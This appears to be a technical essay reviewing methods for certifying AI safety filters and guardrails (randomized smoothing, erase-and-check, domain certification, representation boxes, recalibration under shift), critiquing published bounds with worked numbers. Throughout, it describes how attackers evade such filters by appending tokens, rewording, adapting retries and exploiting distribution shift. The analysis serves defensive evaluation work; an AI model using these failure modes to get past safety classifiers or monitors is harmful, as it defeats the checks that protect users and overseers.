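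The guarantee covers only the voting filter. A poster might still fool the old filter by changing a single word, and the proof doesn't make that less likely. To get the guarantee, the forum has to let the vote decide every comment. At 1,000 copies per comment, that means 200 million runs a year instead of 200,000. The voting filter also makes its own mistakes, so the forum would have to measure its miss rate and over-blocking rate from scratch.

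The proof also assumes an exact vote, but the forum would count only a sample of copies each time. In the example above, the true share for an altered comment could be as low as 62.9%, and a vote over 100 copies would then give the wrong result a little under 1% of the time. With 1,000 copies, this would almost never happen.

### Short comments and changed meanings

Masking 90% of words leaves about 20 visible words in a 200-word comment, but only about one in the forum's nine-word comment about the guitar solo. About 39% of that comment's copies would be blank (0.9^9). If the old filter allows blank texts, it can block at most 61% of the copies, so the forum could certify the comment against at most one changed word. Even that would require the old filter to block a copy showing only "it".

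The best-known version for text is in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained classifiers on masked texts, which helped, but masking reduced accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 96.2% to 91.1% as the masking rate rose from 40% to 90%. Accuracy at judging whether short film reviews were positive fell from 91.2% at a 40% masking rate to 81.4% at 80% and 49.6% at 90%. A news story contains many clues to its topic, but one word, such as "love", may determine whether a review is positive, and one word can also determine whether a comment is abusive.

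Their certificates are also less secure than the simple bound. They multiply the maximum fall in the share by a factor β, which is the fraction of copies showing a changed word that still get the original answer. This is valid if β is measured for the words the attacker changes. But they estimate β for randomly chosen words, and an attacker would choose words that matter more than average. In the experiments, they use the overall vote share as β. They also report that the typical review classification withstands one changed word at masking rates of 20% to 40%, which is impossible under their inequality. The published pseudocode seems to count the check for zero changed words as a success for one word, which would explain the discrepancy.

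A masking certificate does not cover a comment with an extra word, because the proof compares texts of equal length. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words at random instead of masking them, a technique that *RS-Del* (2023) developed for detecting malware. Its guarantee covers any mixture of added, removed and replaced words up to a total of r. For a classifier with two labels, r is the largest number for which the share is above 1.5 − ρ^r, the same condition as for masking.

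| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Median changes certified | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 8 | 13 |

Smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.2 to 5.2 points. When an attack program replaced words in the test emails with near-synonyms, an ordinary spam classifier's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 36.2%, while the smoothed classifier's stayed above 95%. But a spammer can easily change seven words in a 228-word message, and the typical certificate doesn't cover that many changes.

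All these certificates guarantee the same answer across a region, which is desirable only if that answer is right for every input in it. Changing one word turns "I'm going to hurt you after the show" into "I'm going to hug you after the show". If a filter blocks the first comment and its certificate covers one-word changes, it has to block the second as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning. The problem is worst for short comments, where changing three words may alter a third of the text.

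Masked copies also read badly, and *CluCERT* (2025) describes replacing the hidden words with similar ones. However, the proof above works only if the copy contains no information about the hidden words. A similar replacement does give information about the original word, so the limit of 1 − ρ^k no longer follows, and the method needs a different proof.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply voting to a language model's decision to refuse or answer a request. They keep the system's own instructions visible and hide part of the user's message. If P is the probability that the mask hides every word the attacker changed, they certify the winning answer when it leads by more than 1 − 2P. The derivation above requires a lead of more than 2 − 2P. Suppose the model refuses 55% of masked copies, a lead of 10 points,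 and P is 60%. The paper's condition is met, since 1 − 2P is negative. But a word the attacker changed is visible in 40% of copies, so refusals could fall to 15%. The paper's certified limits are therefore unreliable. In separate tests that don't depend on those limits, the success rate of automated attacks on the language model Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### What a finite number of queries can certify

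Smoothing needs so few runs because hiding words limits how fast the vote can change as the input changes, whatever the underlying filter. An unmodified classifier has no such limit, so we may be unable to infer anything from its answer on one input about its answer on a neighboring one.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, face this problem with explanations. They start with an explanation of one decision, such as a list of feature weights, and ask how far from the original input it still holds. The inputs are lists of numbers. Fidelity measures how well the explanation predicts the model's output at a given point, and θ is the lowest acceptable fidelity. The trust region is the largest box around the original input x₀ in which fidelity never falls below θ:

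maximise w, subject to fidelity(x) ≥ θ for every x within w of x₀ in each coordinate

An explanation with a large trust region can serve for many inputs, so an operator doesn't have to compute a new one for each.

The algorithm queries points in a box. If they all pass, it tries a bigger box, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. The simplest version picks points uniformly at random. The most elaborate one samples around several centres, drops the centres with the best fidelity, and spends the remaining queries near the worst points found so far.

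A box contains infinitely many points, so Dhurandhar and colleagues can only certify it approximately. They prove that after Q uniform queries, the lowest fidelity observed is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q · F)

where F is the share of the box in which fidelity is within ε of its minimum. With 1,000 queries and an F of 1%, the chance of missing the bad area is at most 0.005%. With an F of one in 10,000, the limit is 90%, which is almost no guarantee. The analyst doesn't know F, because that would require knowing where the explanation fails.

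Bad areas can easily be this small when there are many features. Suppose an explanation fails only when ten particular features are all in the upper half of their ranges. This is true of one in 1,024 points in the box, so 1,000 random queries have a 38% chance of missing the failure. With 20 such features, the chance is 99.9%.

If 1,000 random queries from a box of inputs all meet the threshold, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the box violates it. This is the ordinary bound for a sample without failures, and an attacker could still find an input in the remaining 0.3%. Queries to the original model can't certify every point in the box without an assumption about the points between them. For example, if the score can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, and one point scores 0.1 above the threshold, then every point within 0.05 of it also meets the threshold.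 Smoothing methods can make a worst-case claim from queries alone because, as Dhurandhar and colleagues point out, they certify a smoothed version of the model.

### Erasing what an attacker might have added

A poster could also keep an abusive comment intact and add friendly or meaningless words until the score drops below the threshold. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense against this. It removes the last token of the text (a word or piece of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full text and every shortened version, and blocks the text if the filter flags any version.

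If the poster added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original comment. So if the filter blocks the original comment, erase-and-check must block it with any such ending. No sampling of endings is necessary. In symbols, for harmful texts P drawn from some distribution and any added ending α of up to d tokens,

Pr( erase-and-check flags P + α ) ≥ Pr( the filter flags P )

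The right-hand side is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful texts, which someone has to measure. If the forum's filter misses 9 of 100 randomly drawn harmful comments, the upper limit on its miss rate is 15.2%, as in the previous section. Erase-and-check would then catch at least 84.8% of such comments, with or without added endings. This guarantee holds for every ending, but only on average across comments, and it doesn't help with comments that the filter would miss even without an added ending.

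Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as a filter and measured a detection rate of 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They estimated this rate from 60,000 draws to average out the randomness in Llama 2's answers, but the draws include only 520 different requests. If those requests were a random sample from a larger population, the miss rate in that population could be about 10%. A second filter, a small trained classifier called DistilBERT, caught all 120 of its test requests, so its miss rate could be up to 2.5% on requests similar to those in AdvBench, which also supplied the classifier's training examples.

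An automated attack reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens. Erase-and-check with a limit of 20 tokens would have caught every attacked text whose original version the classifier flagged.

Erase-and-check flags an input if the filter flags any of its shortened versions, which lets it certify up to d added tokens. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions can certify at most d/2, because a longer ending could corrupt most of them. Erase-and-check can rely on a single flag because safety filters mainly need protection against attacks that get harmful text accepted. Few people will attack a filter to get their own harmless comment blocked.

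The method is most likely to go wrong on harmless texts. The request "How do I make a bomb costume?" becomes a request for a bomb when the method erases the last word. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless texts. In the experiments, with up to 20 tokens erased, the method wrongly blocked only about 2% to 3% of harmless requests. But ChatGPT had written these requests, and typical examples asked about supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. A forum where harmless posts use violent phrases, such as "killing it on stage", should expect a higher rate.

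The method also gets slower against stronger attackers. If the added tokens can be scattered through the text, the program has to try removing every combination of tokens. For a 20-token text with up to six additions, it checks 60,460 versions. The small classifier took an average of 28 seconds per request at that limit. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions is faster, and it caught more than 90% of attacked requests in a test where the added tokens came at the end. But it provides no certificate, because the program may skip the version with exactly the added tokens removed.

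These guarantees do not cover rewording. If a poster rewrites the abusive part of the comment, no shortened version equals the original, so the result depends on whether the filter flags the new wording.

### Bounding the output instead

The guarantees so far apply to inputs near a known text. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound what a language model produces for any input at all. Their example is a health chatbot that users might trick into giving advice on tax fraud. They want a limit ε on the probability of a given unwanted answer y that holds for every prompt x:

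Pr( y given x ) ≤ ε, for every x

Their method uses two models. The main model writes an answer. A small guide model, trained only on health texts, then calculates how likely it would be to write the same answer, without seeing the prompt. Let L(y | x) be the main model's probability for the answer, G(y) the guide's, and N the number of tokens. The system releases the answer only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

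where k controls how strict the system is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to respond.

On one try, the system produces y with probability at most L(y | x), and it releases y only if L(y | x) is below the limit, 2^(kN) · G(y). The probability of releasing y is therefore at most that limit on one try, and at most T times the limit over T tries. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds however the prompt is worded.

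Suppose k is 5 and the answer is 20 tokens about tax fraud. If the guide gives each token an average probability of 1/256, the bound on one try is 2^100 × 2^(−160), or about 10^(−18). If it gives each token of a health answer of the same length a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2^40, which is far above 1 and so doesn't restrict that answer.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, treating general-knowledge answers as unwanted. They could keep the probability of every unwanted answer in their test set below one in 100,000 while rejecting 15% of good medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the model's score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%.

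There are too many possible answers about tax fraud to list them all or add up their probabilities. If there are 10^12 ways to phrase an answer and each has a probability of at most 10^(−10), the total could be anything up to 1. Emde and colleagues therefore certify a finite sample of unwanted answers and use it to represent the rest.

The bound applies separately to each answer on the list. They suggest that a company receiving ten requests a second could aim for a limit of about 10^(−9) if it can tolerate one listed answer a year. That is about right for a single answer, since the company would receive 315 million requests a year, but with 1,000 answers on the list, the same limit would allow up to 315 listed answers a year.

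The guide also scores an answer without its context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns but not to one about showering. Emde and colleagues doubt that the guide can distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A health guide might assign nearly as high a probability to "take twenty tablets" as to "take two tablets", so the method is better at keeping a chatbot on topic than at keeping its answers safe.

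### Boxes around harmful representations

Kezins and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026, certify an unmodified classifier by checking only its last step. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The classifier multiplies each number x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ( Σ w_i x_i + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

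They collected the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each number. A higher total always means a higher score, so the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest total. Since each number can vary independently within the box, that total is

z_min = Σ min( w_i l_i, w_i u_i ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample. The calculation is exact and needs one or two multiplications per number, whereas methods that follow a region through all of a language model's layers accumulate errors until the bounds are useless.

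A box around texts that the classifier blocks can also contain points that it would allow. Suppose each representation has two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is zero, and the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a total of zero. Two toxic texts have the representations (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the classifier blocks them. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the total is −2 and the score is 0.12. The box therefore fails the check, even though there may be no text with that representation.

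Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the axes to align with the data. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two texts, where every total is 2. They also tried grouping similar representations and drawing a separate box around each group.

The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts to set two thresholds for each classifier. The higher threshold gave the best balance between misses and false alarms, and the lower one was the lowest score among the 100 toxic texts. For Llama, the two were the same. Every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds.

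Each single box was certain to contain a failure, because it enclosed all 10,000 toxic texts and each classifier scored at least one of them below the lower threshold. Kezins and colleagues cite these low-scoring texts as evidence that the counterexamples reflect real misses and not just corners of the box that contain no texts. That is a fair point, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same misses. Those misses come with readable text, whereas the counterexamples are lists of numbers that nobody can convert back into a comment.

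A box without counterexamples guarantees nothing about texts outside it, and it might contain few unseen toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic texts, and it contained only 23% of the 100 they had held back. Using separate boxes raised this to at most 28%.

### Testing the Gaussian certificate

Kezins and colleagues also describe the toxic representations with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of one or more bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes its spread. The classifier's total for points from one cloud follows an ordinary bell curve with mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w. Converting the threshold τ into a total, t = ln( τ/(1 − τ) ), gives the share of the mixture that the classifier blocks:

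share blocked = Σ π_c · ( 1 − Φ( (t − m_c) / s_c ) )

They call this share a probabilistic certificate. The table compares it with the classifiers' results on real texts.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Certified share at that threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Toxic test texts blocked, out of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Lower threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
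| Certified share at that threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

BERT's certified share at the lower threshold of 0.13 is 100%, yet at least one of the texts used to fit the mixture scored 0.070, so the classifier would allow it. Both can be true because 99.5% also rounds to 100%, which leaves room for 50 misses among 10,000 texts. The certificate can never mean that the classifier blocks everything, because a bell curve extends indefinitely and some of it always lies below any threshold.

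BERT's 55% at the higher threshold is harder to explain. A classifier that blocks 55% of toxic texts has less than a one in a billion chance of blocking 86 or more out of 100 random ones. Llama's result has the same problem, since a classifier that blocks 80% has about a two in ten billion chance of blocking all 100. Those counts are somewhat too favourable because the thresholds were set using the same 100 texts, but the rank argument from the previous section accounts for that. If the texts are random draws, that argument limits Llama's miss rate to 2.95% at 95% confidence, while Llama's certificate implies 20%. Either the test texts are unlike the other 10,000, or the clouds fit badly.

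A bad fit is plausible for Llama because its representations were too long for Kezins and colleagues to estimate how every pair of numbers varies together. They instead treated the numbers within each cloud as unrelated. In the two-number example, both toxic texts have the same total, and the classifier blocks both. If the cloud is fitted without the link between the two numbers, its total has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.8, which implies that the classifier blocks only 76% of such texts. The error can also make a classifier look safer than it is.

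For BERT, Kezins and colleagues used one Gaussian cloud that included all the correlations between dimensions. Along the classifier's weights, the cloud has the same mean and variance as the scores of the 10,000 texts, so the certificate amounts to fitting a bell curve to those scores and reading off the share above the threshold. An analyst could instead count the texts that score above the threshold, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the texts were a random sample of toxic comments, the Clopper–Pearson formula would turn that count into a bound with a stated failure probability. The Gaussian certificate has no stated failure probability, and collecting more texts wouldn't correct the error if the scores don't follow a bell curve.

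BERT's two figures may explain why the threshold matters so much for it. According to the fitted curve, about 45% of toxic texts score between 0.13 and 0.48, so lowering the threshold catches nearly all toxic texts but also blocks many more harmless ones.

A fitted distribution can summarise how a classifier scores texts like those in the sample, and can help to compare thresholds. The 90% figure is a share of points drawn from that distribution, most of which correspond to no text. It is also a share of comments only if the distribution matches the comments that people post. It doesn't cover a poster who searches for gaps in the classifier, because that person's comments don't follow the distribution.

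Neither kind of region covers harmful texts that the language model represents inaccurately. Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step and take the representation as given. If someone disguises a threat so well that its representation resembles that of a concert review, the threat falls outside the region, and the classifier can allow it without violating any certificate.

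## When new inputs differ from the sampled ones

Suppose the music forum randomly samples 300 of last year's harmful comments, and its filter allows 30 of them. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 13%, so the forum certifies that the filter misses at most 15% of harmful comments. Nothing that happens later can make this wrong about last year, but four kinds of change can keep the forum from relying on it next year.

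| Change after release | Assumption that fails | What the forum might notice |
|---|---|---|
| New topics, languages or users | Future comments come from the sampled distribution | More comments in another language or from new accounts; a different spread of scores |
| New kinds of harm | "Harmful" means what it meant when moderators labelled the sample | User reports that fit none of the moderators' categories |
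| An updated classifier | The certified classifier is the one in use | Saved comments get different scores when the forum runs them again |
| Posters who react to blocks | Comments don't depend on the filter's earlier decisions | Several similar comments from one account, the last of which gets through |

The first kind can raise the miss rate even if the filter treats every comment as before. Suppose 270 of the sampled comments were in English and the filter missed 21 of them (7.8%), while 30 were in Spanish and it missed 9 (30%). If the forum gains members in Spain and half of next year's harmful comments are in Spanish, the expected miss rate is 18.9%.

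New kinds of harm matter because classifiers are much better at some categories than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that on its Instagram test data, guardrails averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Suppose the forum bans impersonating musicians, which adds 1,000 comments a year to the 10,000 it already counts as harmful. If the filter misses 800 of the new ones and still misses 1,000 of the others, its miss rate rises from 10% to 16.4%.

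An operator can easily overlook an update if the supplier changes the model without changing its name. To detect such updates, the forum can save 300 comments and rerun them through the classifier every week. If an update changes 1% of decisions on such comments, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 decisions will change. If both versions are available, the forum can also compare them on live traffic without labelling any comments. But even if they disagree on only 0.1% of comments, or 200 a year, the miss rate would rise by two percentage points if all 200 were harmful comments that only the new version allows. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the updated classifier, scoring a fresh calibration set and recalculating the threshold before using the classifier.

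### How much error rates change on new sources

Several recent studies trained a classifier, or set its threshold, on one source of text and tested it on another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The study set each classifier's threshold using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On 500 harmless messages from real chatbot users, one classifier, MTK, had false-alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly have raised the rate to about 9%.

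Setting the threshold on real users' messages brought MTK's false-alarm rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK also caught fewer attacks. With the language model Llama-2, average detection across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one type, MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so a small shift in harmless traffic could greatly change how many of those attacks an operator catches.

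*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports a similar failure with much smaller changes. Xiao tested a guardrail that flags an AI email agent's reply when it looks too much like the records the agent retrieved. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two agents using 192 harmless replies, none of which were flagged. The test used the same four kinds of task, but with newly worded requests and different record formats. The guardrail then flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one agent (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%).

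If the calibration replies had been independent, Xiao's rule for choosing the threshold would have limited the false-alarm rate to about 4% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 request templates. Counting each template once gives a limit of 11.7%, which is above the first result but below the second.

A classifier's scores may not show that it is failing on new inputs. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors, using thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset. On other datasets, including one with instructions hidden in emails and tables, they missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. They gave the missed attacks, on average, at least a 99% probability of being safe, so an operator who reviewed only borderline scores would have found almost none of them.

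In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier benefits from being tested on the same sources it was trained on. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity. For six datasets, Fomin compared accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy after leaving the whole dataset out of training. Accuracy fell in all six cases, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. The size of the drop was also hard to predict. When Fomin left out a dataset of attacks on AI agents, a classifier built on one language model caught 98.9% of those attacks, while a classifier built on another model caught none.

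*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell the most, by 57.2 points. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that allows nearly everything would also have scored much worse on the new set. The harmful prompts can be separated out using the published totals.

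| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are ranges because the totals don't show how each guardrail did on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard was much worse at catching the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it had caught very few harmful prompts before and caught about as many of the new ones. Young wrote the new prompts using attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they aren't a random sample of what users send.

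These changes are large compared with the margin in a typical certificate. The forum measured a miss rate of 10% and certified 15%, a margin of five points. For the larger of the two prompt-injection datasets that Jawad and colleagues used, the margin at a 10% target was 2.6 points. These margins allow for an unlucky sample, not for a change of source. A larger calibration set makes the margin smaller, so the same shift is more likely to exceed it.

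A forum's comments probably change less from month to month than these datasets differ from each other. The studies are therefore better evidence about a guardrail calibrated on public benchmarks and then used on a real site than about one calibrated and used on the same forum.

### Repeated attempts

If a filter misses 1% of harmful comments and a poster makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because most filters give an identical comment the same score every time and reworded versions of one comment are similar.

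Suppose each comment has its own miss rate, which is the chance that any random rewording of it gets through. If 90% of harmful comments have a rate of 0.1% and the other 10% have a rate of 9.1%, the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts, about 10% of posters with the first kind of comment and nearly all with the second kind have succeeded, or 19% overall. At the extreme, 1% of comments always get through and the rest never do, so retrying doesn't help anyone.

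Retries can also succeed more than 63% of the time if posters learn from blocked attempts. If every comment has 100 possible rewordings and the filter misses one of them, the average miss rate is 1%, but a poster who never repeats a version is certain to succeed within 100 attempts. A certified average miss rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 1% to 100% after 100 attempts.

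Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a guardrail prompt that CRISP, their adaptive search, had certified for a miss rate of at most 10%. They made up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the guardrail allowed any version. At most 2 of the 30 attacks (7%) succeeded. Guardrail prompts from two ordinary optimizers let through 80% of attacks, one within 40 attempts and the other within 100.

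The same CRISP prompt had missed about 2% of attacks in the main test. At that rate, 87% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts if retries were independent, so this guardrail must have blocked most attacks in nearly every version.

Thirty attacks are too few to show that the success rate is at most 10%. With 2 successes in 30, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 19.5%, and a guardrail with a true rate of 10% would allow two or fewer successes 41% of the time. Showing a rate of at most 10% would have taken 61 attacks with no more than two successes. The 3,000 individual attempts can't replace those extra attacks, because results for versions of the same attack are correlated.

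Even a larger test would cover only this way of altering attacks. Jawad and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance and used the same ones against every guardrail, whereas a real attacker can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. They describe the test as a diagnostic, not part of the certificate. The certified edit distances in the previous section hold for any number of attempts, but only if the attacker changes no more than the permitted number of words.

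### Reference examples that must cover every kind of harm

Some guarantees rely on future inputs being similar to a set of reference examples. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe a guardrail that asks a language model to grade how malicious a request is, for example from 0 to 9. The instructions include requests that already have grades. The paper calls these anchors, though they have nothing to do with the if-then rules of the Anchors algorithm. The guardrail calculates an average grade from the probability p(q) that the model gives to each digit q:

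s = Σ q · p(q), summing over q from 0 to 9

The theorem compares s with the correct grade s*. With enough reference examples, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every request in what the paper calls the evaluation support,

|s − s*| ≤ label error + scale error + 9 · (ε + ε_LM)

Here ε is the remaining uncertainty about which grading standard the examples represent, and ε_LM measures how far the language model is from an ideal reader of those examples. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

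1. The reference examples include at least one for every relevant combination of harm category and severity, and their grades are nearly correct.
2. Enough such examples identify the intended grading standard.
3. The language model behaves nearly like the ideal reader, and the digits can express the correct grades.

The proof takes the second assumption as given. It doesn't directly use the coverage part of the first, but good coverage is a reason to believe the second. The proof also assumes that the language model is close to an ideal reader, and the guarantee depends heavily on how close it is. The guardrail blocks requests that score above 4.5. If ε + ε_LM is 0.1, the theorem's error bound is at least 0.9, so it can't guarantee the right decision for a request whose correct grade is between 3.6 and 5.4. If the sum is 0.5, it can't guarantee the right decision for any request.

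The theorem also describes a simpler score than the one SelfGrader uses. SelfGrader combines a grade for maliciousness with one for harmlessness and ignores the least likely digits.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the reference examples and check their format, category and grade, then inspected the remaining ones themselves. Their instructions list ten harm categories with a range of grades for each, which makes 30 combinations, plus two grades for harmless requests. But the instructions set a minimum of only ten examples. If every combination counts as a separate region, a run that produced ten examples would leave at least 22 of the 32 regions uncovered.

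One of their experiments shows how much a missing category can matter. They changed the policy so that the guardrail should block all medical questions. With the general reference examples, it blocked 0.42% and 0.67% of the questions in two medical datasets. After they added medical restrictions to the policy and medical requests to the examples, it blocked 94.31% and 92.67%. This is encouraging for operators who know which category to add, but the guardrail still allowed about 6% and 7% of the questions, so including examples from a category doesn't ensure correct decisions on every input in it.

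An operator could check coverage in three ways:

- List the combinations of category and severity and count the reference examples in each. This is cheap, but it can't reveal a category that nobody thought of.
- Remove all the examples from one category, test the guardrail on harmful requests from that category, and repeat this for the others. The results suggest how the guardrail would handle an unforeseen kind of harm.
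- Have reviewers assign a category and severity to a random sample of real harmful requests. If all of 300 requests fall into combinations that have an example, then at most 1% of such requests fall outside them, with 95% confidence.

Covering an attack in the reference examples may not improve its detection, however, and may weaken detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling one type of attack. With the language model Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of the target attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK works differently from SelfGrader, but an operator who adds reference examples to either should retest every category.

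Once reviewers have labelled a random sample of real requests, they can also count how many of the harmful ones the guardrail allows. This count gives an ordinary bound on the miss rate without assuming anything about coverage.

### Repairs that reuse old labels

Several methods can repair a certificate after the input distribution shifts, but not all of them give a finite-sample bound.

| Repair | Finite-sample bound? | Main cost |
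|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by known group shares or density ratios | Yes, if behaviour within groups or on each text is unchanged | Old labels carry less information |
| Reweighting by estimated density ratios | Only with a proven limit on the estimation error | Errors are largest for unfamiliar texts |
| Conformal methods for drifting data | Yes, with an extra term that depends on the drift | Nobody can measure the drift exactly |
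| Online threshold adjustment | Yes, for the average over past comments | Prompt labels, including for missed harm |
| Shift detection | No | False alarms and missed shifts |
| Certification on a fresh sample | Yes, for the period sampled | New labels each time |

Reweighting estimates the new miss rate from old labels. If an old comment's text is five times as common next year, it counts five times. The weight is the density ratio

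w(x) = (probability of x in new traffic) / (probability of x in the old sample)

In the Spanish example, each Spanish comment gets a weight of 5, because the Spanish share rises from 10% to 50%. Each English comment gets 0.56. The weighted miss rate is then 18.9%. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

and it gives 108 here, so the 300 old comments carry about as much information as 108 new ones.

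For a finite-sample bound, the forum can calculate a separate limit for each language with δ/2, then average the two limits, weighted by each language's share of next year's comments. The limits are 11.6% for English and 49.4% for Spanish, for an overall limit of just over 30%. That is about twice the original 15%, mainly because the sample contained only 30 Spanish comments. The calculation assumes that the filter's miss rate within each language stays the same.

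For most shifts the shares are unknown, but the analyst can train a second classifier to tell old comments from new ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a comment a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). A comment with a c of 50% gets a weight of 1, and one with a c of 99% gets a weight of 99. A small error in c can therefore change the result a lot, and the usual bounds don't account for that error.

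Reweighting also needs old examples that resemble the new ones. If nobody posted in Finnish last year, no weighting of last year's comments can show how the filter treats Finnish. Fomin could identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If old and new comments were that easy to tell apart, most old comments would get a weight near zero, and a few would determine the estimate. Fomin also tried reweighting for a different purpose, training classifiers to work better on new datasets. None of the seven standard fixes tested, including reweighting, closed the gap, and they changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

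Conformal methods can also give recent examples more weight without estimating density ratios. Let w_i be the weight of calibration example i, fixed in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution that produced example i and the one that produces the next comment. If the examples are independent, the average miss rate exceeds its target by at most

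2 · Σ w_i d_i

Suppose the distance grows by one percentage point a month. Equal weights on the past 12 months give an average distance of 6.5 points, so the miss rate could be 13 points above its target. Using only the last three months reduces that possible excess to 4 points but discards three quarters of the labels. Nobody knows the actual distances, which is also the difficulty with the transfer bounds for text variants.

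### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

The forum could also change its threshold each time moderators find a harmful comment. If the filter missed the comment, the threshold goes down; if the filter blocked it, the threshold goes up slightly:

new t = t − η · (miss − α)

Here t is the threshold, α is the target miss rate, η sets the size of the steps, and "miss" is 1 for a missed comment and 0 for a blocked one. With α at 10% and η at 0.02, each missed comment lowers the threshold by 0.018 and each blocked one raises it by 0.002.

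Scores are never below zero, so once the threshold reaches zero, the filter blocks everything and can't miss. The threshold therefore never falls below −η. Adding up all the steps over T harmful comments, starting from a threshold of t₁, gives

average miss rate ≤ α + (t₁/η + 1) / T

With a starting threshold of 0.8, the average is at most 14.1% over the first 1,000 harmful comments and 10.4% over the first 10,000. These bounds hold with certainty for any sequence of comments, even if posters choose them to defeat the filter.

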